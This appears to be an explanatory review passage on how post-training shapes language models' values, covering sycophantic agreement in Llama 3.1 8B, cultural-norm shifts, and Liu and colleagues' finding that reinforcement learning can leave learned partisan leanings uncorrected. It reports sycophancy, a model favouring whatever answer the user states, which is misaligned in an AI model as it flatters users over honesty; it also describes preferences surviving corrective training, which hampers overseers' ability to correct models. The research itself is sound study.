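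Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that post-training often changes tendencies the models already have. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B already has the parts that make the model favour an answer the user has stated, but the ten strongest have more than twice the effect after post-training. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared how models weigh a person's own preferences against the norms of their culture. Post-training moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms.

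Neither comparison separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of post-training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated them for three base models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They used survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently, and varied the share of training examples that matched each group's answers. Every model first had supervised fine-tuning. Some were then trained with reinforcement learning, some with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another, and some with both.

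All of these methods exaggerated the imbalance in the examples when the models answered directly. For instance, if 70% of the examples matched the Democrats, more than 70% of the model's partisan answers would match them after training. The effect was weakest when reinforcement learning came last, and stronger after supervised fine-tuning alone or when direct preference optimisation came last.

Reinforcement learning was also worse than supervised fine-tuning at removing a preference. Liu and colleagues gave copies of Llama 3.1 8B political leanings of different strengths and then tried to make them neutral. Further supervised fine-tuning made every copy neutral when the new examples were roughly balanced. When the further training included reinforcement learning, some copies stayed partisan regardless of the mix of examples.

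This may be because Liu and colleagues' reinforcement learning method uses the average reward for a group of answers as its baseline. If a model gives the Democratic answer every time, every reward equals the baseline, so the rewards don't change the model's weights, even if the engineer is rewarding only Republican answers. A preference learned by imitation can therefore survive reinforcement if the model never tries the alternative.

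Liu and colleagues measured opinions on surveys rather than fitting utility functions. Researchers could find out how much of a utility function comes from reward by fitting one to the same model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. The measurement after pretraining would be the hardest, because a base model has not yet learned to answer questions by choosing an option. Liu and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning partly to teach their models to reply with an option's number. For a base model, researchers could instead compare the probabilities it gives to different endings of the same sentence, though these might only reflect what people tend to write.
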